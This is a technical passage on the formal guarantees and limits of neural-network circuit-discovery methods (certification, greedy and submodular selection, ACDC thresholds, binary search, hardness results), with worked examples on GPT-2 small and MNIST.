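On MNIST, certification took about 18 seconds per neuron, roughly 2,000 times as long as sampling. At that rate, testing each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges once would take about a week. The actual time would be far longer, because each query would involve a transformer with about 124 million parameters instead of a network with 10,479.

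Time limits also weaken the guarantee. The verifier had 45 seconds per query in the input experiment, and some queries ended without an answer. If a search keeps a component whenever its query goes unanswered, the circuit it finds is still certified but may no longer be minimal.

Exact verification methods also scale poorly to attention layers, as *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes. That paper certifies individual attention mechanisms and leaves circuits of several heads as a next step. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check only narrow claims about transformer circuits, such as whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on every input in a declared set. Tan and colleagues also describe current work on verified circuits as limited to small models.

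Statistical guarantees take much less computation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) bounds the average recovery of IOI circuits in GPT-2 small instead of their worst case. For a circuit of 13 heads, 102 samples were enough to certify an average recovery of at least 0.90, and 357 for 0.95. But a bound on one circuit's average recovery does not bound the recovery of larger circuits, so it cannot replace monotonicity in the proofs above.

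### What a strict test leaves out

In these experiments, excluded neurons are patched with values close to their original ones. For the combined test, the patching region contained only images whose pixels were within 0.012 of the original's. In IOI, by contrast, ablation with a corrupted input removes the information about which name appears twice.

A small patching region can make almost any circuit pass as faithful. If the region shrank to the original image, every patch would match the clean values and even the empty circuit would be faithful. One run of the third experiment did return an empty circuit, which the researchers excluded from their results. In the second experiment, certified MNIST circuits grew from 11.3 neurons to 23.2 as the allowed pixel difference increased from 0.005 to 0.05. Their size therefore depends partly on how sensitive the model is to small changes, not only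 on how many neurons carry information about the digit.

Enlarging the regions makes the test more meaningful but can leave almost the whole network in the circuit. In the input experiment, raising the allowed difference on MNIST from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average size of the certified circuit from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons.

The deeper objection is that a monotone test may no longer identify what is sufficient for a task. One can make any test monotone by accepting a circuit only if it and every larger circuit containing it pass the original test. In the XOR network, this rule accepts only the full model and the set of the first five nodes. It rejects {v1}, which computes the output perfectly, because adding v2 would make the circuit fail. The rule finds the components that one must include so that nothing added later can interfere, but many researchers want the smallest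 set that performs the task.

For IOI, this difference could affect whether a circuit includes the negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues' smaller circuit leaves out. A patching-robust circuit would have to include them if their output varied enough across the patching region to push the error above δ.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) makes a numerical score monotone in a similar way. Wu et al. measure unfaithfulness as |1 − f|. In their example from GPT-2 small on a single subject–verb agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. They define pessimistic unfaithfulness at a given size as the largest value at that size or any larger one, so it can never rise with size. Under this definition, the 31-edge circuit has a score of about 80.

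They argue that a small circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence, as two different curves can cross at a point. In their view, adding edges should bring the circuit's overall behaviour closer to the model's, even if the match on that prompt gets worse. The possibility of coincidence is a good reason to distrust a result on one prompt, but the argument assumes that larger circuits match the model better overall, which is the point in dispute. Wu and colleagues also attribute the extreme values mainly to a denominator close to zero rather than to a large gap between the circuit's output and the model's.

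Pessimistic unfaithfulness is monotone only along the sequence of circuits that one method produces. If two methods find the same 31-edge circuit but add different edges afterwards, that circuit can receive two different scores. Computing the score also requires testing the larger circuits, so monotonicity does not reduce the number of tests.

### Certifying stability under changes to the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify a different property: whether a search would return the same circuit if the dataset changed slightly. They run an existing discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the data, deleting each example with probability p. They keep a component if the method selects it with probability above a threshold τ, reject it if the method leaves it out with probability above τ, and otherwise abstain, which also excludes it from the circuit. With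 99.9% confidence, decisions to keep or reject a component stay the same under any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The main vision experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. Larger datasets and other settings allowed up to 59.

Since this method only reruns an ordinary search, it works on GPT-2 small and takes about 2.4 times as long as a single run. On IOI, the certified circuits reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG. However, the certificate covers only which components the circuit contains, not whether the circuit is faithful or a larger one would be.

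In the vision models, the accuracy of these circuits is not monotone: it rose with circuit size, peaked and then fell. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the full ResNet-101 model classified 78% of images correctly, while certified circuits with about a third of its channels reached 95%. Anani and colleagues attribute the fall to competing or spurious features, such as neurons that respond to hands and wrists in pictures of digital watches. But they tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that labelled every image a digital watch would have scored 100% on watches. Part of the gain may therefore come from removing the evidence for other classes.

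## What greedy selection guarantees

A search that deletes components can use a monotone yes/no test, but one that starts from an empty circuit needs a score that rises as it adds edges. Greedy selection starts from an empty circuit and adds the edge with the largest marginal gain at each step. If faithfulness were non-negative, monotone and submodular, k steps would always reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score possible with k edges. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this bound in 1978.

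### The 1 − 1/e bound

Let S_i be the greedy circuit after i steps, and let S* be the best circuit with k edges.

1. f(S*) ≤ f(S* ∪ S_i), because adding edges to S* cannot lower its score. This uses monotonicity.
2. f(S* ∪ S_i) is at most f(S_i) plus the separate gains, at S_i, of the edges in S* that S_i lacks. If these edges join S_i one after another, none gains more than it would have gained by joining S_i first. This uses submodularity.
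3. None of these gains is larger than f(S_{i+1}) − f(S_i), because greedy selection measured all of them and took the largest gain available. This uses the greedy rule.
4. At most k edges are involved, so f(S*) − f(S_i) ≤ k · [f(S_{i+1}) − f(S_i)].

Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best score, and after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left. That gap was f(S*) − f(∅), which is no larger than f(S*) because f is non-negative. Hence

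f(S_k) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] · f(S*) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · f(S*)

Greedy selection of k edges is guaranteed at least 75% of the best k-edge score when k is 2 and 65% when k is 10, and the guarantee approaches 63.2% as k grows. If selection continues for r steps, it reaches at least 1 − e^(−r/k) of the best k-edge score, which is 86% for r = 2k and 99% for r = 5k.

Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, proved that no algorithm with a comparable number of tests can guarantee more than greedy selection. They also describe stronger variants, which try every possible starting set of q edges and continue greedily from each. For a 300-edge circuit, setting q = 1 raises the guarantee only from 63.27% to 63.40%, but in GPT-2 small it multiplies the number of tests by about 32,000.

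Basic greedy selection takes about 9.7 million faithfulness tests to build a 300-edge circuit in GPT-2 small. Under submodularity, an edge's gain cannot have grown since it was last measured, so the search can skip most of these tests by ruling out any edge whose old gain is below the best new one. Without submodularity, a skipped edge may have become the best choice.

Gu and colleagues run fewer tests on image regions by remeasuring only the promising candidates. For one image classifier, this cut model runs per image from 1,736 to 872 while keeping 97% of greedy search's score on their main faithfulness measure. Their guarantee for this shortcut assumes that the score is monotone and, apart from a small remainder, submodular.

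### The smallest circuit that reaches a target

Researchers often fix a target score, such as 0.85, and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it. Suppose some circuit of m edges reaches the target t. By the same argument, each greedy step closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap to t. If greedy selection takes T steps and is still short by r before the last one, then r ≤ t · e^(−(T−1)/m), which gives

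T ≤ 1 + m · ln(t/r)

For example, if 200 edges are enough for a score of 0.85 and greedy selection is 0.001 short of that score before its last step, it returns at most 1,350 edges.

This is one of several bounds that Laurence Wolsey published in 1982. algnotes' *Set Cover / Wolsey’s generalization* describes the versions for real-valued scores as unsatisfying. In this one, for instance, r depends on how the run ends. The bound is simpler when the score takes only whole-number values. Greedy selection then uses at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d times the minimum number of edges, where d is the largest possible gain from a single edge. If the score counted how many of 100 test prompts a circuit gets right, the factor would be at most 5.2.

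A better algorithm could not avoid the logarithm in general. The set cover problem is to cover n items with as few of the available sets as possible. The number of items covered is a monotone submodular score, and *Set Cover (unweighted version)* proves that greedy selection needs at most about ln n times the minimum number of sets. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of (1 − ε) ln n for any fixed ε above 0, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm that takes only slightly more than polynomial time. According to the lecture notes *Approximation Algorithms*, later work proved the same result assuming only P ≠ NP. These are worst-case results, and a particular network's scores could be easier to search.

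### Nearly diminishing returns

The greedy bound weakens gradually if a score is monotone but not quite submodular. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, introduced the submodularity ratio γ to explain why greedy selection of variables for a linear regression works well in practice. For any circuit L and any set S of up to k further edges, the ratio compares the edges' separate gains with their joint gain:

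γ = the minimum over L and S of Σ_{e in S} [f(L + e) − f(L)] / [f(L ∪ S) − f(L)]

The minimum excludes pairs with no joint gain. A single edge has a ratio of 1, so γ is at most 1. It equals 1 exactly when the score is submodular.

Only the second step of the proof changes. The separate gains may now add up to as little as γ times the joint gain, so each step closes at least γ/k of the remaining gap to the best score, and greedy selection reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of that score. Das and Kempe proved this for R², the share of variance that a regression explains, but the argument works for any non-negative monotone score. The bound on the separate gains has to hold only for circuits L that lie inside the final greedy circuit.

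Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, add a second number, the curvature α, which measures redundancy. It is the smallest number for which every edge keeps at least a share 1 − α of its gain, whatever else joins the circuit. The guarantee becomes

f(S_k) ≥ (1/α) · (1 − e^(−αγ)) · f(S*)

| γ | α near 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
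|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 44% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An OR gate has α = 1, because either edge adds nothing once the other is present. An AND gate has γ = 0, because neither edge adds anything alone. The table shows that γ affects the guarantee much more than α does. The worst possible curvature lowers the guarantee by at most 37 percentage points, while a γ of 0 removes it altogether. Bian and colleagues also show that the k-step form of the bound is tight. For every α and every positive γ, they construct a function on which greedy selection does exactly as badly as the bound allows.

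They also describe an earlier, additive way to relax submodularity. If an edge's gain can grow by at most ε as the circuit grows, greedy selection of k edges scores at least (1 − 1/e) · f(S*) − kε. For 300 edges and a best score of 1, this bound is positive only if ε is below about 0.002.

These bounds all require a lower limit on γ or an upper limit on ε. One example of strong cooperation between edges is enough to prove that γ is small, but proving that it is large requires checking every L and S. Bian and colleagues found this too slow in experiments with no more than 14 elements, so they computed γ only along the path that greedy selection took. In one set of small optimisation problems, even these values ranged from about 0.15 to 1.

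*Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016) gives a lower bound on γ without the enumeration for a broad class of statistical models. Here f(S) is the best fit a model can achieve with the features in S. If the fit, as a function of the model's coefficients, curves downward at a rate between m and M, then γ is at least m/M.

The result does not carry over to circuits, because it relies on refitting all the coefficients whenever a feature is added. Refitting makes f monotone, since it can set an unhelpful feature's coefficient to zero. A circuit keeps the network's original weights, so a harmful edge cannot be zeroed out in this way. A transformer's performance also does not curve downward everywhere, as the S-shaped response of attention to its scores shows.

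### An example with two useful edges

Suppose a network has three edges, a, b and c. Adding a to an empty circuit raises faithfulness by 0.1. Adding b and c together raises it by 1, but neither raises it alone. Once b and c are both present, adding a has no effect.

| Circuit | f |
|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 |
| a | 0.1 |
| b | 0 |
| c | 0 |
| a, b | 0.1 |
| a, c | 0.1 |
| b, c | 1 |
| a, b, c | 1 |

This score is monotone. With a budget of k = 2, greedy selection picks edge a first. Adding either b or c then doesn't raise the score, so it picks one arbitrarily and ends at 0.1, while the best circuit, {b, c}, scores 1. With L = ∅ and S = {b, c}, the separate gains from b and c add up to 0 and their joint gain is 1. So γ is 0, and the bound guarantees only that greedy selection scores at least 0.

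If a added 0.001 instead of 0.1, greedy selection would end with a thousandth of the best score. Since a's contribution could be made even smaller, monotonicity alone doesn't guarantee any positive fraction of the best score, however small. In this example a third step would reach a score of 1, but a larger network might have hundreds of weak edges like a, and greedy selection would add all of them before adding b or c.

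Testing edges in pairs would find {b, c} immediately. But GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, and a path through two nodes needs three edges at once.

On IOI with corrupted-input ablation, no single edge improves the empty circuit, because a path has no effect until all its edges are included. The full model still scores 1. Once k is large enough for some k-edge circuit to score above 0, γ is 0 at the first step. All edges are tied at that step, so the first choice depends only on how the program breaks ties.

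With zero or mean ablation, an edge into the output can have some effect on its own, so γ need not be exactly 0. It may still be very small, because an edge deep in the network, added without the edges that feed it, carries a value that does not depend on the prompt.

### Harmful edges

If a score is submodular but not monotone, ordinary greedy selection can also fail badly. Suppose 300 edges each add 1 to the logit difference, but a further edge z fixes it at 2 whenever the circuit includes z. Adding z to the empty circuit gains 2, and this gain falls by 1 for each other edge already in the circuit. The other edges each gain 1 without z and 0 with it. No edge's gain increases as the circuit grows, so the score is submodular. Greedy selection takes z first and stays at 2, although the 300 other edges together reach 300.

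Random greedy selection reduces this risk. At each step it lists the k edges with the largest gains and adds one of them at random. If fewer than k edges have positive gains, dummy entries that change nothing fill the rest of the list. In the example with k = 300, it picks z at the first step in only one run out of 300, and once the circuit contains two other edges, z no longer has a positive gain. For any non-negative submodular score, the method reaches on average at least 1/e, or 37%, of the best score at that size. If the score is also monotone, this guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e.

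Double greedy selection applies when the circuit has no size limit. It starts with an empty circuit X and the full model Y, and goes through the edges once in any order. For each edge, it measures the gain p from adding the edge to X and the gain q from removing it from Y, counting negative gains as zero. It then adds the edge to X with probability p/(p + q) and otherwise removes it from Y. If both gains are zero, it adds the edge. By the end, X and Y are the same circuit, which on average scores at least half as much as the best circuit of any size. For the edges of GPT-2 small, this takes about 65,000 tests.

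Both methods still require submodularity, so series paths rule out their guarantees for edges too. They also require a non-negative score, but some circuits score below 0. Adding a constant c to every score fixes this, but double greedy selection then guarantees only c/2 less than half the best original score.

Neither method suits researchers who want a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour, because maximising f favours circuits that outperform the model, and closeness to the model is generally not submodular.

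### A difference of submodular functions

Any score can be written as g − h, where g and h are both submodular. To see why, take the function p(C) = −|C|²/2, where |C| is the number of edges in C. Every pair of edges has an interaction of −1 in p. If no pair has an interaction above M in f, then f + M·p has no positive interactions and is submodular. So is M·p, and

f = (f + M·p) − M·p

In the three-edge example, the largest interaction is +1, between b and c, so M = 1 is enough.

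A search can use this form to improve a circuit in rounds. It replaces g with an additive function that is never larger than g, and h with an additive function that is never smaller than h. Each replacement equals the original at the current circuit. The difference between the replacements is a lower bound on f. The k edges with the largest weights maximise this bound, and they form the starting circuit for the next round. The score never falls between rounds, but the search can stop at a circuit that is far from the best.

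The decomposition exists for every score, so it cannot by itself guarantee a good result. For example, a score could be 0 for every circuit with fewer than k edges and 1 for every circuit with more. Among circuits with exactly k edges, one could score 1 and the rest 0. This score is monotone, but testing circuits of other sizes does not help find the k-edge circuit that scores 1. For k = 3 in GPT-2 small, there are about 5.7 trillion candidates, and a search would test half of them on average. No algorithm can guarantee a positive fraction of the best score for all monotone functions without a search on this scale.

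*Redundancy Meets Synergy* (Lin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies the decomposition to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The goal is to save memory by keeping only k experts per layer. Ranking experts individually can keep several that duplicate one another and drop some that matter only in combination.

They therefore estimate the value of a set of experts with a second-order expansion around the full model:

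U = Σ d_i − ½ Σ Σ H_ij, summing over the experts kept

Here d_i is the value of expert i, and H_ij is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the switches of experts i and j. A positive H_ij means the two experts are redundant, and a negative one means they cooperate. Lin and colleagues prove that maximising U is NP-hard when both signs occur. They split H into its positive and negative parts, which turns U into a difference of submodular functions, and improve the selection in rounds.

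They avoid computing second derivatives by averaging the product of the two switches' first derivatives over many inputs. One could do the same for circuits, since EAP already computes a first derivative for each edge's switch. But any guarantee would apply to the estimate U, not to the measured performance. The expansion also captures only pairwise interactions near the full model, so it would miss a three-edge OR gate.

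### Scores computed once

Methods that rank edges by attribution scores skip the repeated measurements that the greedy theorem requires. Elenberg and colleagues analyse a similar method, which scores each element once by its individual value, f({e}), and show that it guarantees γ/k of the best score. For 300 edges, this guarantee is at most 0.33% of the best score, even under perfect submodularity.

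Choosing edges by their separate scores can produce a low-scoring circuit because it may select duplicates. Suppose 300 copies of one edge each score 1 alone and still score 1 together, while 300 other edges each add 0.99 regardless of what else is present. Keeping the 300 edges with the highest separate scores selects only the copies, so the circuit scores 1. Greedy selection takes one copy and 299 of the other edges, and scores about 297.

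Even this weaker theorem does not cover selection by attribution scores. EAP and exact patching score an edge by its gain when added last, after all the others, rather than first. Suppose edges a and b each provide 0.99 of the performance, having both adds nothing more, and a third edge, c, adds 0.01. Faithfulness is then monotone and submodular. Ablating a or b alone changes nothing, so both score 0, while c scores 0.01. With a budget of one edge, ranking by these scores picks c and gets a faithfulness of 0.01, while greedy selection picks a or b and gets 0.99. Making c weaker would shrink the ranking's share of the best faithfulness toward zero, so the ranking guarantees no constant fraction of the best, even when every assumption of the greedy theorem holds.

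Selecting the n best edges has a guarantee that requires neither monotonicity nor submodularity. Suppose the additive estimate, on the same scale as f, is within ε of f for every circuit of n edges. The selected circuit has the highest estimate, so its true score is within 2ε of the best possible with n edges. But this requires the estimate to be accurate for every circuit of that size, including small circuits that are far from the full model, where EAP takes its gradients.

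A compromise is to recompute the gradients after every step. Elenberg and colleagues show that a method of this type, orthogonal matching pursuit, reaches 1 − e^(−m/M) of the best score in their setting. For circuits, recomputing EAP scores after each of 300 additions would take about 900 passes through the network instead of millions of tests. The updated scores would also reflect whether one of two duplicate edges had already been added.

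The theorem would not apply to this method, for the same reasons as before. The method would also have trouble starting, because no single edge changes the output at the empty circuit on IOI, so every edge has a gradient score of 0.

### Connected circuits

The greedy bound applies when the only constraint is a limit on the number of edges. It does not apply when the edges must also form paths from input to output, because the third step of the proof then fails. That step compares the edge that greedy selection adds with every missing edge of the best circuit, but a connectivity rule may forbid some of those edges until others have been added. For example, when Hanna and colleagues grow a circuit backwards from the output, they cannot add a valuable edge near the input until the search has built a path back to it.

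Elenberg and colleagues cite work that extends constant-factor guarantees to a family of constraints called matroids. In a matroid, every subset of an allowed set is also allowed. Connected circuits do not have this property, because removing one edge can break the only path from input to output.

Some connectivity problems do suit greedy selection. algnotes gives the example of linking all the points of an undirected graph using edges with the smallest total weight. Each useful edge merges two separate groups of points, so progress can be measured from the first step, and the greedy method finds the exact optimum. A circuit, however, has to link its input to its output along directed edges, and a path has no measurable effect until its last edge is in place.

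One could drop the requirement and delete useless edges afterwards. Deleting edges that have no effect leaves the score unchanged, but it does not restore the guarantee, because γ is still 0.

### Edges, nodes and paths

None of the greedy, random greedy or double greedy guarantees applies to edges in IOI under corrupted-input ablation. The 2ε bound for additive estimates still applies, and one can still measure the finished circuit's score. Neither requires an assumption about how edges interact, but the measured score does not show how much better another circuit of the same size might be.

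Attention heads are a more practical unit. True greedy selection, which recomputes every gain at every step, takes only 3,419 tests to choose 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Heads can also have an effect alone, since each reads the input directly. The positive interactions that Aghilar and colleagues measured still rule out the full 1 − 1/e bound, so at best the weaker bound with γ could apply.

That bound also requires monotonicity, which the negative name movers violate on IOI. Excluding them from the candidates might make the score monotone on the remaining heads, but the guarantee would then be relative only to the best circuit built from those heads.

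Selecting whole paths avoids the series problem, but two paths that meet at an AND gate behave like b and c in the three-edge example, so γ can still be 0. GPT-2 small also has far too many paths for greedy selection to measure the gain from each one, so the search would have to work from a shortlist. Any guarantee would then cover only circuits built from the shortlisted paths.

Changing the unit does not help if the score is a yes/no test. Even when the test is monotone, as Hadad and colleagues intend, each added component gains 0 until one makes the circuit faithful. A search that starts from the full model avoids this problem because it begins with a circuit that passes.

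## What pruning thresholds and binary search guarantee

Finding a circuit by deleting edges from the full model requires a limit on how much faithfulness can drop. Some methods set this limit for each deleted edge. Others rank the edges once and look for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target score.

### ACDC and its error bound

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) to automate a search that researchers had been doing by hand. Let D(H) be the KL divergence between the full model's next-word probabilities and those of circuit H, averaged over the prompts, with corrupted-input ablation. ACDC then works as follows:

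1. Start with H as the full model, and sort the nodes from output to input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time and run H without that edge.
3. If D rises by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.
4. Stop after visiting every node once.

In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

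Working backwards from the output helps ACDC remove edges that no longer lead anywhere. Suppose edge a feeds a node with two outgoing edges. Deleting either outgoing edge raises D by 0.006, and deleting a raises it by 0.012. With τ = 0.01, ACDC deletes both outgoing edges and then deletes a, which no longer affects D. A search that tested a first would keep it, even though a would stop affecting D once the outgoing edges were deleted.

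The error bound follows directly from the third step. D starts at 0 and each deletion raises it by less than τ, so after T deletions

D(H) < T · τ

This bound requires no assumption about how edges interact, because ACDC measures each rise on the current circuit. Without such an assumption, the bound cannot be improved, since every deletion might add almost τ.

For a large network, the bound is too loose to be useful. With τ = 0.01 and 30,000 deletions, it guarantees only that D is below 300. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 words and word pieces, and a circuit that gave all of them equal probability would have a D of at most ln 50,257, or about 10.8. The bound therefore allows circuits far worse than uniform guessing. To guarantee a D below 0.1, τ would have to be about 0.000003.

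Monotonicity would help very little, adding only that D cannot exceed its value for the empty circuit. Submodularity of −D would make a single pass sufficient, because an edge worth at least τ when ACDC tested it would be worth at least as much in the smaller final circuit. But it would not tighten the bound either.

If a search limits the total D rather than each rise in D, the final error stays within that limit however many edges the search deletes. But early deletions can use up the allowed error, so the search may keep a nearly useless edge just because it was tested late.

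The weak bound means only that τ does not predict D for the finished circuit, which one can always measure directly. Conmy and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and compared the resulting circuits with ones researchers had already identified. ACDC did better than two other methods on IOI and the year task, but it failed in some settings. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it did poorly with corrupted-input ablation, but with zero ablation it recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold above 0.

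### The order of deletion

When two edges form an OR gate, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. The resulting circuit makes one edge look essential and the other irrelevant, although the two are interchangeable.

Conmy and colleagues visited a node's incoming edges from later layers to earlier ones, and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. In this order, if two heads in different layers are exact duplicates, the edge from the earlier layer survives. They treated the order as an adjustable setting and reported that it affected the results in one case.

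The order can also change how faithful the circuit is. In the earlier example of two cancelling edges, the remaining edges R match the model perfectly on their own. Deleting only q raises D by 0.47, deleting only p raises it by 2.33, and deleting both leaves it at 0. Suppose τ = 0.5 and the search considers only these two edges:

- If it tests q first, it deletes q and then p, and ends with a perfect match.
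- If it tests p first, it keeps p and then deletes q, and ends with D = 0.47.

With τ = 0.01, it keeps both edges in either order, although neither is needed.

### Cutting a ranked list

Attribution methods don't depend on the order of deletion because they score all the edges in advance. Keeping the edges whose absolute scores exceed a threshold produces the same family of circuits as the top-n selection in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), because each threshold keeps the n highest-scoring edges for some n.

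If effects were additive and the scores exact, the change in performance would be at most the sum of the absolute scores below the threshold. One could calculate this bound before running any circuit. Without additivity, the sum is no longer a guaranteed bound. For example, two duplicate edges can both score 0, so any positive threshold removes both, whereas ACDC would keep one.

Researchers therefore run circuits of several sizes and check their faithfulness directly, but they search the sizes in different ways:

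- Hanna and colleagues tested 17 sizes between 30 and 1,000 edges, and went up to 2,000 if none of those circuits was faithful.
- *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic in language models, starts with 100 edges and adds 20 at a time until faithfulness is between 99% and 101%. This search would miss the target range if one step took faithfulness from 98% to 102%.
- *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses binary search between 1 edge and 5% of the model's edges to find the smallest circuit with at least 80% of the model's performance.

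Of these, only binary search skips sizes on the assumption that faithfulness is monotone along the list.

### Binary search on a curve that dips

Suppose a ranked list gives this faithfulness curve, and the target is 0.85:

| Edges | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Binary search first checks that the smallest circuit fails and the largest passes. It then tests the middle size, 400 edges, which fails with a score of 0.70. The search then skips all smaller sizes, including 200. The next test, at 800 edges, passes, so the search returns 800, even though the smallest circuit that passes has 200 edges.

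| Search | Sizes tested, in order | Size returned |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 100, 1,600, 400, 800 | 800 |
| Upward until one passes | 100, 200 | 200 |
| Downward until one fails | 1,600, 800, 400 | 800 |
| Full scan | all five | 200 |

Binary search saves almost no tests when there are only five sizes, but it saves many when every size is a candidate. At one second per test, a full scan of GPT-2 small would take about nine hours, and binary search about 15 seconds. An upward scan also finds the smallest passing circuit, but it needs one test for each edge in that circuit. Only the full scan shows that faithfulness falls below the target again at 400 edges.

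Changing the target can change the result of binary search even when the correct answer stays the same. With a target of 0.65, the test at 400 would pass and the search would go on to find 200 instead of returning 800. The smallest passing size is 200 for both targets.

### A single breaking point

Even when adding edges sometimes lowers faithfulness, binary search is guaranteed to find a quasi-minimal circuit and identify one component whose removal breaks it (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*).

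The argument for binary search requires only that the full model pass and the empty circuit fail. The search keeps track of one passing circuit and a smaller failing circuit from the same list. It tests a circuit halfway between them, which replaces the passing circuit if it passes and the failing circuit if it fails. Either way, the larger circuit still passes, the smaller one still fails, and the difference in size between them is halved. When they differ by a single component, that component is a breaking point. The number of tests is still logarithmic, even if faithfulness is not monotone along the list.

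The guarantee is weaker on a coarse list. In the example above, binary search identifies a block of 400 edges that changes the circuit from failing to passing, but not which edge in the block is responsible.

Binary search returns a circuit that is sufficient for the behaviour and contains one component, the breaking point, whose removal is certain to disrupt that circuit. Every other component could be superfluous. If one edge alone produced the behaviour but came last in the ranking, binary search would correctly identify that edge as the breaking point, but the circuit it returned would be the full model and therefore useless.

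A breaking point may also be unimportant in the full model, if a duplicate outside the circuit can do the same work.

Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC often gives interesting results because deleting components one at a time is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. However, Hadad and colleagues prove only that one-pass elimination visits a quasi-minimal circuit, not that it returns one. Suppose edges r and a each add 1 to faithfulness and edge c subtracts 1, so the full model scores 1, and the target is at least 0.85.

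| Edge tested | Circuit without it | f | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | a, c | 0 | keep r |
| a | r, c | 0 | keep a |
| c | r, a | 2 | delete c |

The search returns {r, a}, but r or a alone would score 1. The final circuit therefore has no breaking point, even though the effects are additive. Deleting c first would have led to a one-edge circuit. Binary search on the list r, a, c does better here and returns {r}.

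In Hadad and colleagues' MNIST experiment with the combined test, binary search finished fastest but stopped at larger circuits. One-pass elimination took longer and found smaller circuits. The search based on blocking sets was the slowest but gradually approached the smallest possible size.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Adolfi and colleagues also study how hard it is to find small circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, networks made only of fully connected layers. They prove that deciding whether any circuit of at most u neurons matches the model on a single input is NP-complete. If the circuit must match on every input, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class researchers believe is harder.

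One of the paper's proofs turns the question of whether a graph has a clique of size k, meaning k points that are all linked to each other, into a question about circuits in a network. The network has one neuron for each point and one for each link. A link neuron acts as an AND gate, active only if the circuit includes the neurons for both of its points. The output is 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 link neurons are active. A sufficiently small faithful circuit exists exactly when the graph has a clique of size k, so a fast way to find small circuits would also be a fast way to find cliques.

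All connections in this network have non-negative weights and excluded neurons output zero, so adding neurons can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful. Finding the smallest circuit is therefore NP-hard even when the faithfulness test is monotone. The network has only four layers, so restricting the problem to shallow networks would not make it easy.

Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximation to the smallest circuit, assuming standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP. No polynomial-time algorithm can do any of the following for every network:

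- return a circuit that exceeds the smallest size by at most a fixed number of neurons;
- get within any chosen percentage of the smallest size, however small the percentage, with more computing time allowed for smaller percentages.

They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic algorithm: those that are fast but wrong in a small number of cases, fast and correct with high probability, or always correct and fast with high probability.

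These results do not rule out an algorithm whose circuits are always at most, say, twice the smallest size. For a related problem, finding the smallest set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit, Adolfi and colleagues do rule out such a guarantee for every fixed factor.

These approximations all concern the circuit's size, and the circuit must still match the model's output exactly. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs to future work. Allowing approximate outputs would not help with the clique network, because its output is always 0 or 1 and a score of at least 0.85 requires an exact match. It might make the problem easier in networks with continuous outputs.

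The results also describe the worst case, and they concern neurons, not edges. Transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons, so the theorems apply to neuron-level searches in them. Trained networks might still have structure that makes small circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the evidence so far is against it. For a single input, researchers can also translate the search into a logical satisfiability problem and use existing solvers, which often work well in practice.

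Their table of results leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a subset-minimal circuit of any size on a given input. One-pass elimination does so when the test is monotone, but monotonicity doesn't make the smallest circuits easy to find.

### How the target changes a comparison

Even with a full scan, the choice of target can determine which of two models appears to have the smaller circuit. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same billion tokens. One copy received ordinary training, while the other also trained on inputs whose word representations had been slightly altered to increase its errors. Both chose the right name in more than 99% of IOI sentences.

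Elimadi ranked the edges of each model by absolute EAP-IG score and tested circuits at 16 sizes. The table gives the smallest tested size that reached each target.

| Target | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model's circuit is about half as large as the other model's at 70%, but eight times as large at 95%, where it contains about half of all the edges in the network.

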